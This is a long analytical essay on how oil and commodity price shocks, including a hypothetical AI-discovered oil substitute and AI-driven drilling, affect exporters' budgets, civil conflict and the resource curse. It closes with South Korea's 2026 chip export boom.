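According to the World Bank, economists had estimated that a 50% fall in the oil price, if caused by extra supply, would raise world GDP by about 0.8% in the following years. Exporters would lose what importers gained, but importers tend to spend more of each extra dollar. Instead, world growth slowed from 2.8% in 2015 to 2.4% in 2016.

Weak demand caused a good part of the price fall, and weak demand does not stimulate growth. The World Bank also found that many of the countries expected to benefit from cheaper oil did not. China gets most of its energy from coal, and its government regulates fuel prices. Several other importers used the price fall to cut fuel subsidies, which helped their budgets but left drivers paying about the same. Many oil importers also export metals or crops, whose prices were falling too.

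The United States had become a large oil producer as well as the largest consumer. Drillers and mining companies halved their investment in two years, which took about 0.2 percentage points off American growth in both 2015 and 2016. A rising dollar hurt American exporters in other industries. The governments of oil-exporting countries cut spending abruptly. The World Bank's forecasts of world growth were too high between 2014 and 2017, and developing economies that export oil account for about 40% of the overestimate, although they produce a much smaller share of the world's output.

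An AI-discovered substitute for oil could well resemble the 2014 price crash for its first few years. Those who lose oil income have to cut spending at once, while those who gain from cheaper oil spend the gain slowly, and governments keep some of it. A substitute need not come with a slump, as the 2014 crash did, but the price would not recover.

### Selling before the substitute arrives

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named the green paradox in 2008. He argued that a policy or technology that threatens to replace fossil fuels later can make their owners sell more of them now, because the threat makes oil left in the ground less valuable.

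Suppose oil sells for $80, costs $20 to extract and will probably sell for $120 in ten years. The owner of a barrel can make $60 by selling it today or $100 by selling it in ten years. At 5% interest, the later $100 is worth $61 now, so the owner may as well wait. Then a laboratory announces a substitute that will cap the price of oil at $70 starting in ten years. Waiting would now bring only $50, which is worth $31 today, so the owner would rather pump at once. If every owner could pump without limit, the price would drop immediately to about $51, at which selling now is worth the same as waiting. The loss would reach exporters' budgets ten years before the substitute went on sale.

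Some evidence from financial markets supports this. Norman and Schlenker studied the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. On days when the bill's odds of passing rose in betting markets, oil futures prices fell for both near-term and distant deliveries. They estimate that its passage would have raised world oil use at the time by 2% to 4%. An earlier study of the American acid rain programme, by Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, found that coal prices fell after the programme was announced in 1990, but found only weak evidence that power stations burned more coal.

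Oil producers who expect a substitute can't simply pump their existing wells faster. Extra oil needs new wells, and a company that expects the substitute to cap the price at $70 a barrel will be less willing to pay for a deep-water field that takes fifteen years to earn back its cost. Fear of a substitute may therefore reduce drilling and raise the price for a while. Most state producers also did not raise output much in late 2014, when the price was collapsing.

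Two kinds of producer are exceptions. Shale firms recover most of a well's oil within a few years and can sell it in advance at a fixed price, so a threat ten years away matters little to them. States such as Saudi Arabia keep wells idle to support the price and could open them, as Saudi Arabia did in 1986. The green paradox is therefore most likely to cause harm when those states stop believing that the oil they are holding back will become more valuable. Lower prices would make it harder for the substitute to compete and could delay it by some years without restoring the exporters' lost revenue.

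### Prices and break-even prices in late 2026

Oil is in short supply in late 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the war has since slowed tankers through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. Brent was above $117 on 1 November, according to The National's *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (2026). By 27 November it had fallen to $90.84, according to the Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026) reported $95.66 for January delivery three days later.

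Before the war, the IMF estimated break-even prices for 2025 of about $45 to $50 a barrel for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about $80 for Kuwait, about $90 for Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and about $125 for Bahrain. By those estimates, oil at $95 should balance all of these budgets except Bahrain's.

A break-even price assumes that the state exports a given number of barrels. If the state in the worked example could ship only half its oil, it would need $128 of revenue from each barrel instead of $64, and its break-even price would rise from $100 to $180. The Straits Times' *OPEC+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026) reported on 1 November that most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets.

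The IMF expects output in 2026 to fall by nearly 17% in Kuwait, about 16% in Iraq and Qatar, and about 11% in Bahrain, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). It expects the Gulf economy as a whole to shrink by 4.8%, according to Nagraj's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026). Saudi Arabia, which can send oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, should still grow. Arab News' *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (2026) lists alternative export routes, large reserves and a more varied economy among the reasons some states have coped, but reports the IMF's warning that a long war could exhaust the buffers. In August, the research firm BMI forecast a combined budget deficit of 6.2% of GDP for the Middle East and North Africa in 2026, according to Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast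 to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026).

The war has made the world poorer, the opposite of an upside shock, but it matters for the next price collapse. The IMF's forecast assumes that the strait begins to reopen in March 2027 and that conditions are close to normal by October. Millions of barrels a day would then return to a market whose buyers have spent a year finding ways to use less oil. Because supply and demand respond little to price in the short run, this could push prices down sharply, just as the shortage pushed them up. MEED's *Oil surplus to test government spending in the Gulf* (2026) already predicts that lower prices and higher borrowing costs will squeeze Gulf spending. Iraq is asking OPEC for permission to pump more.

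High oil prices also fund new supply that later brings prices down, as happened with the North Sea and shale. A year or more of oil near $100 strengthens the case for investing in batteries and synthetic fuel. If those technologies then pushed oil prices down, the Gulf states would have smaller savings to cover the lost revenue than they had in February.

### AI in the oilfield

AI can also lower the oil price from the supply side, by helping companies find oil, place wells and keep pumps running. This needs no new factories and no change in what customers buy, so a working method could lead to extra output much sooner than with an oil substitute. Drilling also suits the kind of research AI does best, because each well has a clear measure of success, the number of barrels it produces, and a company can compare thousands of wells.

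Steady technical improvements have made shale oil cheaper to produce. The World Bank reports that shale production costs fell by about 25% after mid-2014 and that output per well nearly tripled in two of the largest shale regions, through better well design and faster drilling.

Cheaper drilling helps high-cost producers most. Suppose shale oil costs $50 a barrel to produce and sets the market price, while a Gulf state's oil costs $10. If AI cuts everyone's costs by a fifth, shale costs $40 and the price falls by $10, but the Gulf state saves only $2. Its margin falls from $40 to $32 a barrel, a loss of 20%. It could make up the loss only by selling a quarter more oil, and if every low-cost producer tried that, the price would fall again.

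*AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* (Martin, 2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study, which suggests that AI's productivity gains at fossil fuel companies will raise global emissions by nearly 5%. For people to burn about 5% more fuel, the price would have to be about 10% lower, at the long-run elasticity of 0.5 used above. In the worked example, oil at $90 instead of $100 would cut the government's oil revenue from $32bn to $28bn, or to about $29bn if it also sold 5% more barrels. This is a rough inference that treats all fuels alike. A loss of that size is manageable if it arrives over ten years.

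AI data centres are also raising demand for electricity, some of it generated from gas, so gas exporters may gain for a while as oil exporters lose. AI could lower the price of oil by improving either drilling or the substitutes for oil, but better drilling would keep some substitutes out of the market for longer, because a battery or synthetic fuel that could compete with oil at $70 a barrel cannot compete at $60. That delay would matter a great deal for the climate. Oil exporters would lose revenue whichever caused the price to fall, and with both causes at work their finance ministries would find it harder to judge whether to wait for the price to recover.

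## Whether lost revenue leads to unrest and conflict

Instability can mean an economic crisis, the fall of a government or an armed conflict, and a country can have one without the others. Saudi Arabia had years of deficits after the 1986 oil collapse, but the royal family stayed in power. Chile had an economic crisis and political upheaval, but no civil war. President Ibáñez resigned in 1931, and within a year soldiers overthrew his elected successor and declared a short-lived socialist republic. In Botswana, the party that had governed since independence in 1966 lost the October 2024 election, a year into the diamond slump, and handed over power peacefully. Neither Chile's upheaval nor Botswana's change of government would appear in data on civil wars, which usually include only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

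Lost export revenue clearly causes economic crises, but economists and political scientists have argued for two decades about whether it also brings down governments or starts wars.

### Why a price fall can push both ways

Much of this research treats joining an armed group as a choice about money. A person fights if

chance of winning × share of the spoils > wage given up

A fall in the price of an export can lower both wages and the spoils of fighting. For example, a coffee picker might earn $5 a day and expect spoils worth $4 a day from fighting. If the coffee price falls by 40%, the picker's wage may drop to $3. The government collects little tax from coffee, so the spoils are still worth almost $4, and fighting now pays better than picking.

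In an oil district, by contrast, few people work in the oil industry, and most earn $5 a day from other jobs. Fighters can seize oil revenue worth $6 a day. When the oil price falls by 40%, those spoils shrink to $3.60 while wages stay at $5, so fighting brings in less than working. Economists call the wage mechanism the opportunity cost of fighting, and the spoils mechanism rapacity, or the state as a prize.

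Bazzi (2014), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, lists two more opposing mechanisms. Lower prices leave a government with less money to suppress a rebellion, but also leave rebels with less money if they get their income from the same commodity.

In the first worked example, the mineral exporter's mines keep producing and its miners keep their wages, but the treasury loses 45% of its revenue. This puts the pay of soldiers, teachers and builders on public contracts at risk. A study comparing mining districts with others would miss much of this effect, because public employees live in both.

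### Civil wars in Africa

The coffee price more than halved in the three years to 2000. New civil wars then began in Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda, the African countries that relied most on coffee, in 2000, 2001 and 2002. Brückner and Ciccone (2010), in *International Commodity Prices, Growth and the Outbreak of Civil War*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They built an export price index for each of 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, using world prices and fixed export shares. They then checked whether wars were more likely to start after the index fell, allowing for each country's usual risk and trend and for anything that affected the whole region in a given year.

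Brückner and Ciccone found that a 20% fall in the world price of a country's exports raised the probability of a civil war starting by 2.8 percentage points, 1.1 in the same year and 1.7 two years later. The usual probability was about 2.8% a year, so the risk doubled. Falls that large happened in about one in ten of the country-years they studied. World prices suit this test because a small exporter's politics rarely affects them. Fear of a war would, if anything, push the price up, which is the opposite of the pattern they found.

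Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, used data on 65 commodities from 1957 to 2007 and found that price changes had no effect on new conflicts, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars a little shorter and less deadly. An earlier version of the paper also looked at coups and found little evidence that price changes caused them.

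Bazzi and Blattman also rebuilt the African result step by step to see what it depended on. They report that it needed a sample starting in the early 1980s, an older coding of which conflicts counted as wars, and a statistical method without the usual correction for small samples. When they kept the sample and method but tried six other measures of conflict, the combined effect was no longer statistically significant.

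Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, replied to Bazzi and Blattman using their own data. They had let each commodity's weight in a country's price index change with its share of exports. If unrest ruins a cotton harvest a few years before a war, cotton's weight falls and the index moves even though no world price has changed. With fixed weights, a rise of about a fifth in farm export prices over three years cut the risk of a civil war starting by about 30% across 118 low- and middle-income countries. With changing weights, the effect was less than half as large and could have been zero.

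This doesn't settle the dispute, because Bazzi reports that he and Blattman had also tried fixed weights and still found nothing. Part of the difference is that Ciccone's estimate isolates farm prices. The larger problem is that civil wars are rare. Ciccone's African sample from 1980 to 2007 has 1,007 country-years and a war risk of 2.6%, or about 26 outbreaks, so recoding a few could change the result. The evidence that falling farm prices help start civil wars is suggestive, and Ciccone mostly found no clear effect for minerals, oil and gas.

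### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Comparing districts within one country gives researchers many more violent events to study. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, counted guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and casualties in each Colombian municipality. They tested whether a fall in the coffee price increased violence more in municipalities that grew more coffee, and did the same for oil. Colombia exports enough coffee to affect the world price, so they used other countries' exports to isolate the price changes that came from abroad.

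Coffee and oil prices affected violence as the simple model predicts. Dube and Vargas found that when coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, wages dropped in the coffee municipalities and violence rose there more than elsewhere. When oil prices rose, local governments in the oil region had bigger budgets, and violence rose there too. The same difference between farm goods and natural resources appeared in six other industries.

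Colombia was already at war, so these results concern the amount and location of fighting. Studies in Africa suggest why such effects can disappear in national data. Berman and Couttenier, in *External Shocks, Internal Shots*, divided sub-Saharan Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and matched the location of violent events with changes in foreign demand. In Bazzi's summary, weaker demand led to more violence mainly in places open to trade, such as those near ports. The effect was much weaker for whole countries. Lost exports may therefore intensify a war or move it to new places without being enough to start one.

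### Adding up the studies

In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) reviewed 46 studies of price changes that came from outside the area studied, and averaged 88 comparable estimates from 37 of them. On average, commodity prices had no effect on conflict, because the effects of different commodities cancelled out. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, and higher oil prices increased it. Higher prices for gold and diamonds dug by hand also increased it, probably because rebels can easily steal and carry them.

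The farm effect can be large. Blair and colleagues calculate that the 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. But the effect varies a lot between studies, and a method that allows for this variation can't rule out an average effect of zero. The oil result was the same under both methods they used. Some of the variation fits the wage explanation. For example, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, which use fewer workers per tonne than small farms.

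These results suggest that a cheap substitute for coffee would increase violence in coffee districts, while a cheap substitute for oil would reduce it in oil districts. The effect on buyers also matters. *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Burke, 2020) found that higher food prices reduced fights over territory in farming areas but led to more theft and looting, as people who had to buy food became poorer. In areas that grew no crops, higher food prices increased both kinds of conflict. A discovery that made food cheaper could therefore reduce conflict in places that buy food but increase it in some places that sell it.

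Blair and colleagues found no effect for industrial mining, but they had only four estimates. Another study that Bazzi describes covered 700 mines and 27 minerals in Africa from 1997 to 2010. It attributed 13% to 21% of the region's average violence to changes in mineral prices, with higher prices leading to more fighting. Neither result suggests that cheaper copper would start a war around copper mines.

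### Governments in an oil bust

Smith (2004), in *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999*, studied whether governments fell in 107 developing states. Oil wealth was associated with longer-lasting regimes, fewer protests and fewer civil wars. The 1986 price collapse had no significant effect on whether the rulers of oil states stayed in power. Smith suggested that rulers had used boom money to build institutions and political organisations that held together when the money ran short.

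Hlavac (2010), in *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)*, criticized Smith for measuring oil wealth by oil exports as a share of GDP. Unstable countries attract little investment in other industries, so instability itself can make them look dependent on oil. The criticism is fair, but this bias would make oil states look less stable than they are, and Smith found that they were more stable than other states.

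Smith himself raised a more damaging objection. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, found that oil's apparent boost to the survival of autocracies disappears after correcting for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Some small Gulf monarchies probably became separate states because they had oil and foreign protection. Their neighbours absorbed similar sheikhdoms without oil, so these never entered the data as failures. The correction applies to oil's general effect on survival and doesn't settle how rulers fare in a bust, but it weakens Smith's explanation of why they survived one.

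Algeria is an important exception to Smith's result. After oil prices collapsed in 1986, its government cut imports, and shortages contributed to riots in October 1988, in which soldiers killed hundreds of people. The government then legalised opposition parties. In January 1992 the army cancelled an election that an Islamist party was winning, and the civil war that followed killed 100,000 people or more. The price collapse was only one cause of the war. Because the war began six years later, and most statistical studies look for effects within about three years, they would be unlikely to link the war to the price collapse.

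### More cautious or more dangerous abroad

Blair and colleagues did not analyze wars between states, and researchers disagree about how lost revenue affects an exporter's foreign policy. It may make the exporter more cautious, because weapons and foreign allies cost money. The political scientist Cullen Hendrix found that oil exporters got into more disputes involving the threat or use of force against another state when oil was expensive. Above about $77 a barrel in 2008 prices, they were more prone to such disputes than other states. Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, found that oil made states more aggressive mainly when they had revolutionary leaders, such as Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. The Soviet Union's withdrawal from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe after 1986 also fits the view that lost revenue makes exporters more cautious, though Mikhail Gorbachev had other reasons for it.

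The main counterexample is Iraq, which came out of its war with Iran in 1988 with a very large army and huge debts, some of them to Kuwait. Brent crude fell from about $21 a barrel in January 1990 to $15 in June. Saddam Hussein blamed Kuwait for pumping too much oil, demanded debt relief and invaded in August. Iraq still had the army it had built with earlier oil money and loans, and Kuwait was rich and weak.

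The statistical pattern suggests that states tend to be more cautious when they lose revenue, but it is an average across many mild disputes, and one invasion can do more harm than dozens of mild ones. Russia doesn't neatly fit either the view that lost revenue makes states cautious or the view that it makes them aggressive. It sent its air force to Syria in 2015, when oil cost less than $50 a barrel, and invaded Ukraine in 2022, when oil cost nearly $100.

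A better substitute for oil would remove part of Iraq's motive for invading Kuwait in 1990, since an oilfield is less worth conquering when oil is losing its value, and no neighbour could raise the price by pumping less. The years between the announcement of a substitute and the first large factories could be more dangerous, because an exporter that expected to be much weaker in ten years might settle a border dispute by force while it could still pay its soldiers.

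### When the price does not recover

Most of these studies measure ordinary price swings, but a permanent loss creates different incentives. In 2009 the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel argued that rebellion is most tempting during a temporary slump, because wages are low but the state will soon be rich again. In the mineral example, ten years of revenue at $480m a year are worth $4.8bn to whoever controls the government, ignoring interest. One bad year at $120m reduces that by 7.5%, while a permanent fall to $120m a year reduces it by 75%, though a worker's wage today may be just as low in both cases. By this reasoning, estimates from temporary slumps exaggerate the risk that a permanent loss will lead to a war over control of the state.

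A permanent loss of revenue also weakens the government more than a temporary one. In a short slump, the government can borrow or use its savings to keep paying the army, but lenders won't cover a permanent shortfall. Rebels would have less to gain from winning, but the government would have less money to fight them, and the theory doesn't determine which effect matters more.

The existing data mix temporary and lasting price changes. Brückner and Ciccone note that commodity prices return to their old levels very slowly, if at all, so their study is more relevant than studies of failed rains to a substitute that lowers the price of an export. Bazzi and Blattman found that how long price changes lasted varied widely between commodities, and that many were short spikes. The studies also compare countries within the same year, so they can't measure the effect of several discoveries hitting most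 commodity exporters at once.

Mexican maize is a closer match because its price fell a long way and stayed low. The North American Free Trade Agreement opened the market to American maize in 1994, exposing Mexican farmers to lasting competition from cheaper imports. According to Bazzi's account of a study by Dube, García-Ponce and Thom, the price fell by 59% between 1990 and 2005. In areas suited to maize, rural wages fell, the authorities seized and destroyed more marijuana and opium poppies, and drug cartels spread and killed more people. Dube, García-Ponce and Thom could not determine how much of the price fall was due to the trade agreement.

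These farmers didn't rebel against the state, and many of the killings were probably fights between cartels. Some of the same land could grow an illegal crop that paid well, and armed groups were ready to buy it. The indigo tenants of Champaran had no such alternative when synthetic dye ruined their trade, and their dispute with the planters led to a campaign of civil disobedience and a change in the law.

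## Windfalls and the resource curse

An upside shock can also bring a windfall, for example to a country that owns most of the supply of a mineral the $55 substitute needs. Economists have debated since the 1990s whether such income does a country lasting good. Those who believe in a resource curse offer three main explanations: a booming export can crowd out other industries, its unstable price can discourage investment, and the revenue can make a government less dependent on its taxpayers.

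### How a boom shrinks other industries

The crowding-out effect is called Dutch disease, a name that *The Economist* coined in 1977 for the troubles of Dutch manufacturers after the Netherlands began exporting large amounts of natural gas. W. Max Corden and J. Peter Neary gave the standard account in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982). Their model economy has a booming export industry, other industries that compete with foreign firms (such as manufacturing), and services that foreigners can't supply (such as haircuts and construction).

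When the price of the booming export rises, the mines can afford higher pay, and workers leave factories and service firms to join them. Other employers then have to pay more to keep staff. Suppose a factory sells a machine for $100, pays $50 in wages and $40 for imported parts, and needs the other $10 as a return on its capital. A 10% rise in wages halves that return, and a 20% rise eliminates it. The factory can't charge more because foreign firms sell the same machine for $100. A barber facing the same wage rise can raise prices because barbers have little foreign competition.

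The miners, the mine owners and the government also spend their new income. Much of it goes on things that only local people can provide, such as housing, restaurant meals and construction, so their prices rise. The businesses that provide them hire more staff, many from the factories. Domestic prices rise relative to foreign ones, through either a stronger currency or inflation. Economists call this a real appreciation, and it makes every other exporter less competitive.

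Factories therefore lose workers in both ways, while service firms lose some to the mines and gain others as people spend more. If the booming industry employs few people, as oil and mining usually do, nearly all the pressure on factories comes from spending. Torfinn Harding and Anthony Venables measured the total effect in *The Implications of Natural Resource Exports for Nonresource Trade* (2016). In their main sample of 41 resource exporters, each extra dollar of resource exports reduced other exports by 74 cents and raised imports by 23 cents, so the countries saved almost none of that dollar abroad.

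A decline in manufacturing isn't necessarily a loss, because a country that can buy machines with mineral money has less need to make them. But factories often become more productive through practice. In the 1980s, Sweder van Wijnbergen and Paul Krugman used models to show that, in that case, a temporary boom can leave a country permanently poorer, because it loses skills that don't come back when the money stops. A windfall from an AI-driven discovery would be especially risky, because the next discovery might replace the mineral that the last one made valuable.

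### Unsteady income

Mineral prices swing more than the prices of most manufactured goods, and part of the harm comes from compounding. An economy that grows by 3% two years running ends up 6.1% larger. One that grows by 13% and then shrinks by 7% has the same average rate but ends up only 5.1% larger. The effect on investment is probably more important. A firm halfway through building a plant may need a loan to finish it, and banks are least willing to lend in a slump. Firms that expect this prefer small projects that pay off quickly.

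In *Volatility and the Natural Resource Curse* (2009), Frederick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke found that countries with less predictable growth also grew more slowly, and that resource exporters' growth was less predictable. Resources otherwise had a positive effect on growth, but the harm from volatility was larger. The harm was smaller in countries with well-developed financial systems, which fits the idea that firms suffer because they can't borrow through a slump.

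### A government that needs its taxpayers less

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy popularised the term "rentier state" in 1970 for governments that live mainly off rents from abroad. The mineral exporter in the first worked example, which got 60% of its budget from one mineral, would qualify. A government that lives off income tax has a reason to build schools, roads and courts, because they raise the incomes it taxes. Its taxpayers have a reason to ask how their money is spent, and they can make collection difficult if they disapprove. Mineral rent weakens both incentives, and it also funds police and public jobs that discourage dissent.

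The political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil and mineral exporters were less democratic than similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oilfields from foreign companies and began to collect most of the rent. The reply is plausible, since governments can't rely on revenue they don't receive, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence.

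Governments with similar resource rents can also treat their citizens very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received a little over $8,000 of resource rent per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 by 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the rent when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did, and otherwise keep it for a small circle.

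### Do resource exporters grow more slowly?

Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner started the modern debate with *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995). They compared each country's exports of farm products, fuels and minerals as a share of GDP in 1971 with its growth up to 1989. Countries with a larger share grew more slowly, even after allowing for starting income, trade policy and investment. A country whose share was one standard deviation higher grew about one percentage point a year more slowly, which would leave it roughly 16% poorer after 18 years than it would otherwise have been.

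Critics question what resource exports as a share of GDP measure. Suppose two countries each export $10bn of copper. One has a GDP of $500bn, and the other has a GDP of $50bn because a long war has driven out every industry except mining. Copper exports are 2% of the first economy and 20% of the second. A regression of growth on this share would attribute the second country's slow growth to copper, although copper may be the only thing sustaining its economy. This is Hlavac's objection to Smith's measure of oil wealth, applied to growth.

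In *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* (2008), Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte used World Bank estimates of the value of minerals in the ground. They found that countries with more mineral wealth grew faster, and that dependence on resource exports had no effect once they allowed for its causes. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke answered that these estimates also depend on how well a country is run, because the World Bank calculated them from current mining income, and well-run countries find and mine more. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad pointed out in *The Elusive Curse of Oil* (2009) that many oil exporters had become rich before 1970, so slow growth afterwards doesn't mean that oil made them poorer. They found that oil and minerals had, on balance, raised income levels.

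Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik changed the question from whether resources slow growth to where they do, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006). In their model, ambitious people choose between running a business and grabbing a share of the resource income, for example through corrupt contracts. Where courts and officials are honest, grabbing pays badly, and extra resource income draws people into business. Where they are not, the same income draws people out of it. Using Sachs and Warner's data and an index of institutional quality from 0 to 1, they estimated:

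effect of resource share on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

In a country that scores 0.5 for honest government, a resource share 10 percentage points higher goes with growth about 0.66 points a year lower. In a country with a perfect score, the same difference goes with growth 0.1 points higher. The effect is positive only above 0.93, and 15 of the 87 countries studied scored that well. One interaction term in a cross-country regression isn't strong evidence for the theory on its own, since countries with honest governments tend to have many other advantages.

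Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels avoided some of these problems by comparing towns in one country. Brazilian law gives coastal towns oil royalties according to the position of offshore fields, even if almost none of the oil industry is on their land. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), they found that towns with more oil received more revenue and reported spending more on housing, education, health and other services. Surveys and official records showed that these services, and household incomes, improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all. Some of the money apparently went missing. The towns didn't become poorer, so this was a wasted windfall rather than a resource curse in the strict sense.

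Africa has about 125bn barrels of confirmed oil reserves, yet some 600 million of its people have no electricity at home. In *Africa's energy curse is a political choice*, Arezki and Ross (2026) blame this failure on politics.

Together, the studies give little support to the idea that resources make every country poorer, and more to the idea that badly governed countries waste them. But good government doesn't protect a country from losing the income. Mehlum et al. count Botswana among the countries that escaped the curse, and diamonds financed decades of fast growth there, but lab-grown stones took away a large part of the country's revenue.

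### Spending the money before it comes

News of a resource discovery can change an economy years before production begins. Rabah Arezki, Valerie Ramey and Liugang Sheng studied giant oil discoveries, meaning fields with at least 500 million recoverable barrels, in *News Shocks in Open Economies* (2017). Production typically starts four to six years after the discovery. Investment rose soon after the news, while saving fell and the country borrowed from abroad. As a result, its current account, roughly the balance of trade and income with other countries, worsened for about five years. Output didn't rise until the oil began to flow, and employment dipped slightly. Most of this is a sensible response to expecting to become richer.

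Countries that make large discoveries may overestimate how rich they will become. In *Evidence for a Presource Curse?* (2017), James Cust and David Mihalyi compared growth after giant oil and gas discoveries with IMF forecasts. Over the first five years, growth averaged about 0.8 percentage points a year below forecast. The shortfall came mainly from countries with weak political institutions, while countries with strong institutions grew about as fast as forecast. Some of the shortfall may reflect over-optimistic forecasts rather than damage from the discovery. But the damage is clear in some countries, such as Mozambique, where companies found enormous offshore gas fields in 2010. In 2013 and 2014, state-owned companies borrowed about $2bn with government guarantees, and the government hid most of this debt from the public and the IMF. The government defaulted in 2017, and gas exports did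 not begin until November 2022.

An AI-driven discovery could produce the same sequence in a country that happened to own a mineral the discovery made valuable. The country's credit would improve on the day of the announcement, before anyone knew how much of the mineral factories would need or whether researchers would soon find a way to do without it.

### Korea's chip income

The largest AI-related windfall so far has gone to the economies that make its chips. South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make most of the world's memory chips for AI data centres, and shortages have pushed up prices. The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026) reports that South Korea exported $56.4bn of chips in October, up nearly 260% from a year earlier and almost half of its total exports. IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks*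 (2026) reports that the country's GDP, before adjusting for inflation, grew by 21.9% in the first half of 2026, and that chips accounted for 70% of the increase.

The gain comes mostly from higher export prices, the reverse of the mineral exporter's loss. Real GDP measures how much a country produces, while real gross domestic income also reflects what its exports can buy abroad. In the first quarter Korea's GDP rose by 3.8% and its real income by 13.2% (Choi, *The 'price' of semiconductor determines the signs of recovery in domestic demand*). The gap was the widest since records began in 1960. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, expects chip companies to earn nearly 700 trillion won ($520bn) in operating profits this year, equal to more than a fifth of national income (Lee, 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*).

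In July Korea's central bank warned that the country could develop a "semiconductor Dutch disease" if the boom continued and chipmaking drew workers and capital away from other industries. The Korea Times' *Chip-driven growth could fuel Dutch disease risks* adds that about 60% of chipmaking equipment is imported, which means much of the industry's investment benefits foreign suppliers.

Part of the Dutch disease pattern is visible in South Korea. SK Hynix's average pay almost doubled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, and the central bank estimates that next year's bonuses will average about 570m won ($420,000) a person at SK Hynix and 510m won in Samsung's chip division. Smaller employers can't match this pay. Bonuses in the IT sector contributed 1.3 percentage points of the 3.4% rise in Korean wages in the first quarter (Financial News, 2026). Apartment prices in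 Suwon's Yeongtong district, close to Samsung's headquarters, rose by 0.65% in the last week of August, more than three times the average rise for the surrounding province.

But chip companies have drawn few workers from other industries. Hong Ji-hee (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, summarises a central bank study which found that the two companies' combined sales grew 3.2-fold in three years while their staff grew by 6%, from 156,000 to 165,000. IT manufacturing produces 51% of Korea's manufacturing output with 2.6% of its workers. In Corden and Neary's terms, Korea resembles an oil exporter, where any damage to other industries should come through spending.

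So far there has been little extra spending. Private consumption fell by 0.2% in the third quarter, its first fall in nearly four years, although the economy grew by 1%. Xinhua's *S. Korea's semiconductor boom masks consumption slump amid rate hikes, stock rout* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that households' disposable income also fell. Companies have sent much of the money abroad or kept it there. According to a column in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, the central bank forecast a current account surplus of $450bn for 2026, about 20% of GDP and twice the previous record share, set in 1988. With a surplus of that size, Korea as a whole would lend or invest the same amount in other countries.

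That helps explain why the won has not risen. The Star's *Silicon riches, salary struggles* describes both the Korean and the Taiwanese currency as weak despite repeated government support, which is hard to reconcile with Dutch disease. The trade figures don't fit it well either. Chip exports were about $41bn higher in October than a year before. At Harding and Venables' average of 74 cents in the dollar, other exports should have fallen by about $30bn. The Ministry of Finance and Economy's *Current Economic Situation, November 2026* (2026) puts total exports at $115.3bn, up 93.7%, which implies that exports other than chips rose by about $15bn, or a third. Some of the rise probably comes from storage drives, higher fuel prices and a public holiday that fell in October last year. The boom has not yet pushed down Korea's other exports overall, but one year is too short for factories to close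 and workers to retrain.

Several of those industries are in trouble for reasons that have little to do with chips. Makers of steel, petrochemicals, batteries and car parts face strong Chinese competition and weak demand. According to Financial News, the number of young people in work has fallen every month since November 2022, well before the boom. The boom has made matters worse for some firms and households by adding to inflation, which led the central bank to raise its main rate from 2.5% to 3.25% between July and November. A machine shop or a family with a mortgage pays the higher rate even if it has no connection with chips.

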